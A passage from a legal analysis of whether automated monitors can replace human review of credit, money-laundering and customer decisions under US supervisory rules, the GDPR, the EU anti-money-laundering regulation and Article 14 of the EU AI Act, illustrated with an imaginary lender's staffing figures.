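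A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain covered. Whether the guidance covers a lender's monitor therefore depends on how the monitor works. A fixed rule that stops any loan above €50,000 is not a model under the guidance, because it involves no statistical, economic or financial theory. A statistical monitor that estimates the probability that a refusal is wrong is a model, and the bank should validate it and keep checking its performance. A language model that reads the file and judges the refusal falls outside the guidance, although its errors may be harder to predict than those of the other two.

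Banks that use such a monitor still need controls, despite the exclusion. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine which ones. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the agencies plan to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. Banks can also consult the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and the lexicon of AI terms that the US Treasury published as part of a public-private partnership, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*.

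Software can do part of effective challenge. The agencies accept comparison with other models as one way to assess a model's soundness, and a program can compare thousands of predictions with what later happened. But a program has no standing in the bank, so a person has to press for changes based on its findings. The agencies also warn that relying on common assumptions, data or methods can affect several models at once. This is a good reason not to build a monitor on the same language model as the system it checks, although the guidance does not formally cover either one.

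When a bank buys its monitor from a vendor, the Federal Reserve still regards it as sound practice for the bank to understand the product's design, have it validated and compare its results with real outcomes. This holds even if the vendor withholds the code, data or methodology.

### What an examiner can ask for

Under Rule 8210, FINRA can demand information and testimony from brokerages and inspect their books. An examiner looking into how a firm uses software to review messages and trades could ask for the following records.

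| Record | Source | Must the firm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written supervisory procedures | Rule 3110(b) | Yes |
| Names of designated supervisory staff and the dates they served | Rule 3110(b)(6) | Yes, for at least three years |
| Reviewer, message, date and action taken for each human review | Rule 3110.07 | Yes |
| The software's log of messages it passed | FINRA's 2014 notice | In practice, if the firm counts them as reviewed |
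| A principal's written review of the parameters for selecting transactions | FINRA's 2014 notice | Yes, if software selects them |
| Yearly report on tests of supervisory procedures | Rule 3120 | Yes |
| Prompts, outputs and model versions | FINRA's 2026 oversight report | No, but FINRA suggests keeping them |

FINRA's *Supervision* says that written procedures should identify the specific individuals responsible for each review. A firm that lists only "the system" as the reviewer of messages would therefore have trouble meeting this expectation.

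The optional records in the last row may matter a great deal in an investigation. Suppose a language model passed a message promising guaranteed returns, and a customer complains about it eight months later. The examiner can ask which instructions and model version the firm was using that day, who approved them and what tests that person had seen. If the firm has since changed models and kept only a log entry marked "reviewed", it can show that the software processed the message, but probably not that its system was reasonably designed at the time.

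Many firms would struggle to answer such questions. Few have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026), an article about preparing for SEC examinations.

A bank examiner can ask for the inventory of models, the validation work on a statistical monitor and evidence that someone acted on the findings. The examiner cannot criticise the bank solely because these are missing, and has to show a breach of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. For a monitor that runs on a language model, the examiner would have to start with the bank's own policies and ask how the bank decided which controls were enough.

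## European customer decisions: when a person must be involved

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives customers a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine takes alone. The American rules on brokers and bank models instead describe how a firm should supervise itself. From July 2027, a separate EU rule on money laundering will also require human intervention when a bank uses software to accept or turn away a customer.

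### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22(2) allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

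A lender that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also tell them that the decision is automated and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

Article 22 therefore does not require a person to read every file. A lender that qualifies for an exception can refuse a loan automatically, as long as it has staff to review the cases of applicants who object. If the imaginary lender refuses 10,000 of its 50,000 applicants a day and 2% of those ask for a person, its staff have 200 cases to review. At half an hour each, this takes 13 people, compared with 521 to review every decision. But applicants get this review only after they have been refused, and only if they know they can ask for it.

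A lender that could pay people to make its decisions may struggle to rely on the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Article 22(4) also restricts the use of sensitive data, including health data. If an applicant sends a letter about an illness, the lender may let a language model weigh it in a fully automated decision only with the applicant's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The lender must have suitable safeguards in either case.

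### The SCHUFA judgment

Many lenders buy credit scores from an outside agency, so it can be unclear who has taken the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients took the actual decisions.

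If that argument had succeeded, the woman could not have got a full explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates a score. The CJEU avoided this gap by holding that the score can itself be the decision.

The court reached this result by applying the three conditions in Article 22(1). First, there must be a decision, and the judges found the word broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing. This was undisputed, since SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. Here the judges relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". When a lender draws strongly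 on a score in this way, producing the score counts as an automated decision.

The CJEU also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency whose scores have this effect must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

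The judgment's reach depends on how lenders behave. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score might fall outside Article 22 at a lender whose staff look into low-scoring applications and approve a good share of them. The judges did not say how large that share would have to be.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as applying even where bank employees took part, because they followed the score almost every time. That reading is fair for the score, but the judges did not examine what the employees did or decide whether the lender's own refusal was solely automated. A lender would still be unwise to assume that an employee's signature takes a refusal outside Article 22 if employees nearly always follow the score.

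### Adding a second algorithm

The 49,500 decisions a day that the imaginary lender's monitor releases without human review are still solely automated. The monitor is also a model, so its checks are more automated processing and do not count as human involvement, even if it catches every mistake. This is an inference, because the CJEU has not ruled on such an arrangement, but the wording of Article 22 makes another answer unlikely.

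A good monitor can still help the lender comply, because the recitals call for measures that minimise the risk of errors and prevent discrimination. It makes the decision safer and perhaps easier to defend, but the decision is still automated.

It is less certain that the 500 flagged files fall outside Article 22. They do if the reviewers really decide them. But if the monitor attaches a recommendation to each file and the reviewers almost always follow it, the recommendation could count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. An outside company that ran the monitor and sent its verdicts to the lender would be in much the same position as SCHUFA, and might have to explain those verdicts to applicants. The argument is weaker where the lender runs the monitor itself, because the applicant can get the explanation from the lender.

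### What makes a reviewer's involvement real

Practitioners usually read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring human involvement to be meaningful, although the word "meaningful" does not appear in it. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews reports researcher Cornelia Kutterer's view that the GDPR already requires a meaningful level of human involvement. Kutterer suggests that firms can learn from this when they prepare for the oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act.

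The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes what such involvement requires in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper offers no legal interpretation, and its recommendations are not binding. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective oversight as oversight that has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

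The paper adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to override the system, enough information to evaluate its output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the role. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the Spanish data protection agency also says that an assessment of human intervention must consider the reviewers' qualifications and diligence.

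Formal authority to override an algorithm is not enough, as an example from the EDPS shows. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

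If reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the firm to presume that the decisions are automated and to arrange its oversight accordingly. A high rate of agreement with the system is one warning sign. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't establish whether their review was useful, because the officers could have corrected every error of a system that was right 95% of the time, or they could have overridden it at random and added nothing. A lender therefore also needs to know how many of the wrong outputs its reviewers reversed.

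Airport security offers a way to measure this. Screening software projects fictional threats onto X-ray images and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A lender could similarly add refusals it knows are wrong to its reviewers' queue. The EDPS also suggests that reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the system's, where time allows. The lender could then see how often the system's answer changes the reviewer's mind.

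The EDPS accepts that firms with very large numbers of cases may have to review only samples, but it warns that harm may occur before anyone looks at a case. It recommends heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The paper also proposes that organisations disclose whether their human oversight relies on AI and, if so, which data and methods it uses. The imaginary lender would then have to disclose that a monitor chooses the 500 files its reviewers read.

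### The proposed rewording of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its new version of Article 22 would make clear that a firm can meet the conditions for an automated decision even if a person could have made it. This would remove most of the doubt about whether automation is "necessary" for a loan contract.

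Critics think the change is more than a clarification. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argues that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Losing the prohibition could matter in court, because the judges in SCHUFA relied on it when they held that scoring needs an exception.

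The EU has not adopted the new wording. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the package. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026) reported that final negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun a month later. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped the Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027, but a parliamentary adviser expected it to take longer. Until the institutions agree, firms must follow the existing text as the CJEU interprets it.

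### The British test

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A decision would probably still count as solely automated if an employee approved whatever result the credit score indicated. The same is probably true if a second algorithm checked the decision, since the test refers specifically to human involvement.

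Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. British firms can generally make solely automated decisions without meeting one of three exceptions, although strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The firm must give the customer information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

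In AI guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said that reviewers must take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and weigh it with the other available information. Routinely applying the recommendation does not count as review.

An EU lender that cannot rely on an exception has a strong reason to claim that a person made the decision, and may hire reviewers mainly to support that claim. A British lender has less reason to pretend, because it can admit that software refuses the loans and spend the money on handling appeals instead. It would still avoid the safeguards, though, if it could show meaningful human involvement.

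### Following a money-laundering alert

Banks must also look for signs that customers are moving criminal money, and report their suspicions to the national financial intelligence unit. Software does much of this monitoring. For example, if a café owner deposits €9,500 in cash on four consecutive days, a rule about repeated deposits just below €10,000 can trigger an alert in the bank's system.

In triage, the next stage, an analyst compares the deposits with the café's history. If there was a street festival that week and the café took in similar amounts a year earlier, the analyst closes the alert. Otherwise the case goes to an investigator, who may examine the café's ownership and ask for invoices. A compliance officer then closes the case or sends a report to the financial intelligence unit. The bank decides separately whether to keep the café as a customer.

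Triage is the natural place for AI to close alerts, because most are false alarms and the work is repetitive. A model scores each alert, closes those with the lowest scores and passes on the rest. If a bank has 2,000 alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes, triage needs 63 analysts. If a model closes 1,200 of those alerts, triage needs only 25.

The saving comes with missed cases that are difficult to detect. If one in 200 of the closed alerts deserved a report, the bank would miss six cases a day. Analysts who checked a random 5% of the closed alerts, or 60 a day, would find one of these cases every three or four days on average. Customers will not reveal the others, because nobody complains that a bank failed to investigate them. Monitoring software can also fail to raise an alert in the first place, as happened for years with sanctions screening at the British bank Starling.

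### Human intervention in money-laundering decisions

The EU's new rules on such systems are in Article 76(5) of Regulation 2024/1624, which applies to most firms from 10 July 2027. As published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, the article lets banks and other covered firms take decisions that result from automated processes or AI, on three conditions:

- The systems may process only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, the checks on who its customers are and what they do.
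- Certain decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to start, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or decrease due diligence.
- Customers may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

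The requirement for human intervention applies to accepting customers as well as refusing them. This makes sense for preventing money laundering, where opening an account for a criminal is usually the worse mistake. But it could be a considerable burden for an online bank that opens accounts within minutes at any hour.

The article's wording makes it difficult for such a bank to argue that "subject to" human intervention means only that a person must be available, as under Article 22 of the GDPR. The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate, which suggests that it is part of making the decision. Customers also have a separate right to challenge the result, which would add little if human intervention were available only on request. The article does not specify how long the person must spend on a case or whether one person may approve a batch of cases.

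The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes detailed rules for banks in the EU. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, the EBA policy expert Alain Otaegui says that the technology to fully automate customer checks already exists, and that banks may use AI to automate them to a fairly high degree but must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, wants people to check the results when AI assesses credit, and to do so at numerous points in a long chain of AI processes.

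These interview remarks do not bind anyone. Otaegui's minimum also seems lower than what Article 76(5) will require for opening an account. A human-on-the-loop might step in only when something looks wrong, whereas the article covers "any decision" to accept or refuse a customer. A bank could satisfy both by using software to collect and compare documents and having an employee confirm the outcome. Whether that confirmation is meaningful would depend on the conditions the EDPS describes, including whether the employee has enough time and information to disagree.

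### Watching customers and deciding about them

The table shows how far the decisions discussed above support the conclusion that European law allows machines to monitor customers but not to make decisions against them.

| Decision | Can software take it without a person? |
|---|---|
| Refuse a loan in the EU | Yes, under one of the GDPR's exceptions, which generally come with a right to human intervention |
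| Refuse a loan in the UK | Generally yes, with safeguards and stricter limits for sensitive data |
| Open or refuse an account after money-laundering checks | No, on the natural reading of Article 76(5), from July 2027 |
| Increase or decrease due diligence | No, on the same reading |
| Close a money-laundering alert | Article 76(5) does not list this among the decisions that need a person |
| Report a customer to the financial intelligence unit | Article 76(5) does not list this either |

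The pattern holds only in part. Software may refuse a loan, which is clearly a decision against the customer, but it may not open an account on its own, even though the customer wants one. Closing an alert also goes beyond monitoring, because it ends the bank's inquiry. The closure favours the customer, but if it is wrong, it harms the victims of the crime that produced the money. Article 22 of the GDPR gives those victims little protection, because it protects the person the firm's decision is about.

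A report of suspicion may expose the customer to a criminal investigation, but the usual right to an explanation and a challenge does not apply, because a customer who learned of the report could move the money or destroy evidence. Since the customer cannot correct a mistaken report, a bank has good reason to have a person read each report before sending it, even though Article 76(5) does not require this.

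Under Article 77 of the same regulation, banks that let AI close alerts will still have to record their assessments of suspicious activity, including the information they considered and the result, whether or not they file a report. They must generally keep these records for five years after the customer relationship ends. For an alert that a model closed, a useful record would include the score, the model's version and the data it used.

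An alert can also lead to a decision that does require a person. If the model closes the café owner's alert and the bank's system automatically moves the café to a lower risk category with fewer checks, the bank has decreased its due diligence and Article 76(5) requires human intervention. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court could well find that a suspicion score is itself the decision if the bank closes the accounts of 98 out of every 100 customers who score above a certain level, even though the bank installed the model only for monitoring.

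## The EU AI Act: oversight by natural persons

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to individual decisions about people, while the EU AI Act regulates the systems behind those decisions. The Act requires companies that build or use a high-risk system to make sure that people can oversee it. In finance, this mainly affects credit scoring and life and health insurance. The Act does not require a person to read every output, but it assigns oversight to "natural persons" (human beings), so a firm cannot leave all of it to an automated monitor. How much a monitor may take over is less clear, and no court has had to decide, because these duties do not apply until December 2027.

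### Which financial systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and a system's intended purpose determines whether it is covered. The European Commission's consultation draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), explains how the list applies to finance. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, such guidelines are not binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them.

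| What the AI system is for | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Assessing or scoring a person's creditworthiness for a loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Assessing a person's risk, or setting premiums, for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Detecting fraud in credit applications | No, if this is the system's main purpose |
| Setting a borrower's interest rate | No, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
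| Assessing a company's creditworthiness from its accounts | No |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Handling health insurance claims | No |
| Detecting money laundering | No, unless the system also serves to assess creditworthiness |
| Calculating a bank's capital requirements | No, unless the system also scores customers |

The fraud exception covers some automated monitors. A program that looks for forged payslips is not high-risk, even if the lender also uses its findings to assess credit. But a monitor that checks whether a refusal was right has to judge whether the applicant can repay, so it is probably high-risk. Life and health insurance have no such exception, so an insurer's fraud detector is outside the rules only if it is separate from the system that assesses risks or sets premiums.

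The European Commission treats linked AI systems as one system if they jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person, so a lender cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work between several programs. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents. The imaginary lender's credit model and monitor would therefore probably form a single high-risk system, and the lender's staff would have to oversee the monitor too. The Commission's *Essential Services* gives a similar example from public benefits, in which software flags suspicious applications and a case handler investigates them. The Commission considers the software high-risk because its flags determine which applicants face further scrutiny or delay.

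Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including all the financial ones. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and did not change the wording of Article 14.

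Some lenders may have longer to comply. According to the draft guidelines, a system that a financial institution puts into service before the duties apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit model in November 2027 and run it for years without the oversight Article 14 requires, although the GDPR and banking rules would still apply. If the bank later added a monitor to select which refusals people read, a supervisor could reasonably call that a significant change.

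### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market or uses it under its own name. The deployer is the firm that uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Thorough testing before launch does not satisfy this requirement, because people must be able to oversee a credit model while it is deciding real applications. The paragraph also mentions human-machine interface tools, which could include a screen that shows staff what the model is doing.

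Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In lending, the main risk is discrimination. Oversight has to cover both normal use and foreseeable misuse, such as scoring self-employed applicants with a model built for salaried ones. It matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

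Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a lock that stops a credit model from issuing refusals when its data feed fails. It can also, or instead, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having trained staff check refusals of applicants with short credit histories. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that built-in limits should, where appropriate, be ones that the system cannot override.

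Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the imaginary lender |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that refusals of applicants under 25 have doubled since yesterday |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a confident-looking score can discourage a reviewer from checking the payslips |
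| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 0.3 is a probability of default or a ranking |
| (d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a loan that the model refused |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch off the model and hold new applications until staff can decide them |

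The list describes abilities but does not set how often anyone must use them. If a lender's staff never override the model, the model might be excellent, or the staff might not be looking at the cases.

Paragraph 5 is much stricter but covers only remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If a bank could lawfully use cameras to match branch visitors against a list of suspected fraudsters, two employees would have to confirm each match before anyone approached the visitor. The paragraph does not apply when a customer unlocks a banking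 app with their face, because the customer takes part actively.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This resembles the FSB's account of meaningful oversight but does not mention incentives. The lender's supervisor could perhaps argue that a reviewer whose pay depends on closing files lacks the necessary support, but that would stretch the meaning of "support" considerably.

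The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which limits its choice of oversight. If the instructions require a trained employee to confirm every refusal, a lender cannot replace that employee with an automated monitor. If they only require staff to respond to alerts, the lender has more choice, because Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. A lender that wants automated oversight therefore has good reason to read the instructions before buying the system.

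Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. If a financial institution is subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law, its monitoring duty is "deemed to be fulfilled" when it complies with those rules. It keeps the system's logs with the records it maintains under financial law, whereas other deployers must generally keep logs for at least six months.

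This relief could help a bank automate its monitoring. Governance rules in finance are mostly technology-neutral, so a bank might well meet the monitoring duty with software that tracks the credit model's error rates and reports them to the bank's risk function. But the relief applies only to monitoring under paragraph 5, so the bank must still assign oversight to people under paragraph 2. The Austrian regulator RTR, in *Deployer obligations*, likewise lists the assignment of oversight separately from the monitoring duty. The relief probably does not cover the duties to suspend a risky system and report it either, because the provision mentions only the "monitoring obligation".

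Firms must tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if the system only helps an employee make the decision. The lender would have to inform all 50,000 of its daily applicants, including the 500 whose files its staff review.

### Arguments for automated oversight

The contrast with paragraph 5 is probably the best argument that software may do much of the checking. In that paragraph, lawmakers explicitly required people to confirm each output before a firm acts on it, and they limited the rule to remote biometric identification. If paragraph 1 required a person to inspect every output of every high-risk system, paragraph 5 would add only a second reviewer. Its wording suggests that it adds more, because it bans any action on an identification that people have not confirmed. Credit scoring has no such ban, so a lender can argue convincingly that it may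 act on some scores that nobody has read.

Under the ordinary requirements, people must still be able to monitor a credit model and override it. Paragraph 5 introduces its check with the words "in addition", so these requirements apply to biometric identification as well as to lending.

A provider might also rely on paragraph 3, which allows it to ensure oversight entirely through measures built into the system. Under paragraph 4, these measures are meant to enable people to understand, override and stop the system. An automated monitor that blocks doubtful refusals appears to be such a measure, and it helps with this purpose if it shows a reviewer why it has held a refusal. If it silently sends the refusal back for rescoring, it may improve the result but gives the reviewer no information.

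The Act provides for overseers to use tools. Point (c) mentions interpretation tools, and Recital 73 calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene. Alerts come close to fitting that description. A lender can therefore let software decide which cases deserve attention first, provided the alerts reach someone who can act on them.

A firm could also argue from the stated aim of human oversight, which is to reduce risk. If an automated monitor catches more discriminatory refusals than tired reviewers do, the firm could say that the monitor serves this aim better. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) observe in *Better together?* that the Act does not explicitly make human autonomy an objective of human oversight, although earlier EU policy documents linked the two. Wojdyło's view that European lawmakers gave humans primacy out of respect for dignity is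 harder to support from Article 14(2) alone.

The argument from purpose has a weakness. Paragraph 2 especially covers risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, and a monitor that corrects the credit model's mistakes is arguably part of meeting those requirements, because it makes the system more accurate and robust. Human oversight would then have to deal with whatever the model and the monitor both miss. A lower error rate could justify fewer overseers, since oversight measures must be commensurate with the risk, but the monitor still would not count as an overseer.

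### Arguments for keeping people

The opposing case starts from the words "natural persons" in Articles 14(1), 14(4) and 26(2). An AI agent is not a natural person, however capable it is, so a lender that names one as its overseer has not assigned oversight to any person. This part of the argument is very hard to rebut.

The five capabilities in paragraph 4 add detail to the same point. Overseers must understand the system's limitations, including those of the monitor if it is part of the same system. An overseer who sees only the monitor's green light cannot tell whether the credit model is working or the monitor has failed. Point (d) refers to "any particular situation", so overseers must be able to access individual cases. A lender whose staff could see monthly averages but not open an applicant's file would not meet this requirement.

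But the capabilities do not imply that a person must look at every case. Paragraph 4 requires the system to enable people to override an output, and a reviewer who can open any of the day's 50,000 files has that ability without opening them all. The ability achieves little, though, if nobody knows when to use it. The more files a lender leaves unread, the more its human oversight depends on alerts and samples that lead people to the ones that need attention.

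Corrêa and colleagues treat the choice to have humans oversee AI systems as normative and political. They write that either people or other technologies can oversee a system, and that technology is preferable where the volume of information and the accuracy required far exceed human capability. They link human oversight to fairness because people may correct bias, can answer for the outcome, and can respond with empathy to individual circumstances. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these goals, in part because it has no provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last.

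Taken together, the arguments allow a lender to use software to check outputs that no person reads. The software may also block or delay those outputs, since nothing in Article 14 gives people alone the power to stop a refusal. The lender must still have people who understand the combined system, receive useful information about it while it runs, and can overrule both the monitor and the credit model. The Act does not specify how many people this takes, so disputes at a particular bank will mostly be about whether their oversight is effective.

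Monitors could also check the overseers. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion that Phiri started in June 2026 on a forum hosted by the Commission, the user Remy Wehrung proposes AI agents that continuously check whether human oversight remains available and effective. Another user, Mototsugu Shiraki, replies that software can verify that a review took place but cannot supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them. These posts have no official weight, but Shiraki's objection is sensible. A monitor could report that an employee spent four seconds on a refusal, but only the employee could explain why the refusal was right.

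### What guidance and draft standards add

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published one of the more detailed official guides to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). It is not legally binding, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the July 2026 amendment. The guide is stricter than the wording of the Act. AESIA accepts that a firm may transfer control to an AI system for efficiency, but says the transfer cannot be total and a human must be present at some point in the process.

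AESIA always requires human-in-command. For high-risk uses it usually recommends human-in-the-loop as well, even when the volume of actions is high. It describes human-on-the-loop as review after a fully automated action, and says this is "not particularly recommended" for high-risk uses because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. Its two worked examples are an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid, where an official examines families' applications one by one before setting the amounts.

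The aid example resembles lending, but AESIA notes that the aid system only makes proposals and that the decision is not urgent. A lender that promises an answer within a minute has to decide quickly, but the convenience of a fast answer is a weak reason to take more risk with applicants' rights. AESIA advises human-in-the-loop oversight but leaves the choice of autonomy level to the deployer. A Spanish lender that chose another arrangement should still expect to explain why.

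To counter automation bias, AESIA suggests a forced-error mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether reviewers notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. The EDPS describes a less cautious practice in airport screening, where fictional threats appear among real luggage. A lender could follow AESIA by giving reviewers copies of old files with altered scores, but reviewers who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual.

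Technical standards may eventually carry more weight than such guides. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Human oversight was once part of the draft prEN 18229-1, and AESIA's guide still refers to it under that number. But the version of the *AI trustworthiness framework* that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released for comment in May 2026 deals only with logging. CEN gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date, about six months before the high-risk duties apply.

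In August 2026 the German standards body, DIN, published prEN 18229-3, a draft standard devoted to oversight, under the title *AI trustworthiness framework*. It groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on how quickly people must react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These categories suggest that the drafters do not expect a person to approve each output of every high-risk system. For remote biometric identification, by contrast, the draft has a clause on technically preventing the release of unreviewed outputs, in line with Article 14(5).

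prEN 18229-3 is still a draft, and DIN set a deadline of 7 October 2026 for public comments. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive result at this stage could skip the formal vote, and that comments would be held over for the next version. If they handle prEN 18229-3 this way, the first edition could keep faults that commenters have already pointed out.

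A standard may not settle whether oversight works at a given firm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists based on Article 14 could be easy to apply but fall short of the Act's goal of reducing risk. One could always add another item, such as a maximum shift length for reviewers, and it is unclear how often a firm should repeat the assessment. The alternative is to test whether the overseers catch errors.

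The European Banking Authority mapped the AI Act against EU banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions. The mapping is not binding, but it supports banks that want to build Article 14 into their existing risk management. The lack of contradictions does not mean that a bank satisfies Article 14 by following banking law. A bank that validates its credit model every year under banking rules may still have nobody who can stop the model outside working hours.

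### Three designs for the lender

Suppose the imaginary lender puts a new credit model into service in January 2028, so the high-risk duties apply from the start. It can have people review every decision, only the decisions its monitor flags, or no individual decisions.

If the lender uses 521 reviewers to check every decision, at five minutes a file, it follows AESIA's usual recommendation and has the easiest arrangement to defend. To comply, it must also train the reviewers on the model's weaknesses, give them the authority to reverse its decisions, and ensure that someone can switch it off. With 52 reviewers and thirty seconds a file, the lender would struggle to show that their oversight was effective. Article 14 does not require a review of every output, so the lender might do better to have those 52 people examine fewer files properly.

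**People review only flagged decisions.** Five or six people decide the 500 files that the monitor flags, and the other 49,500 decisions go out unread. The more natural reading of Article 14 allows this, and it seems to fit the draft standard's category of alert-triggered intervention. AESIA would probably object to the unread decisions.

The lender's defence would depend on what people can learn about those decisions. Suppose 200 of the day's decisions are wrong and the monitor flags 150 of them. The other 50 go out, so the monitor's miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that it fails to flag, is 25%. If staff read a random 1,000 of the unflagged files each day, they will find about one error a day. If an update doubles the number of missed errors to 100, they will find about two a day, and may need a couple of weeks to be confident that something has changed. The sample lets people check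 the monitor's performance, as point (a) requires, but slowly. Reading it would take another ten or eleven people, so the whole arrangement would need about 16.

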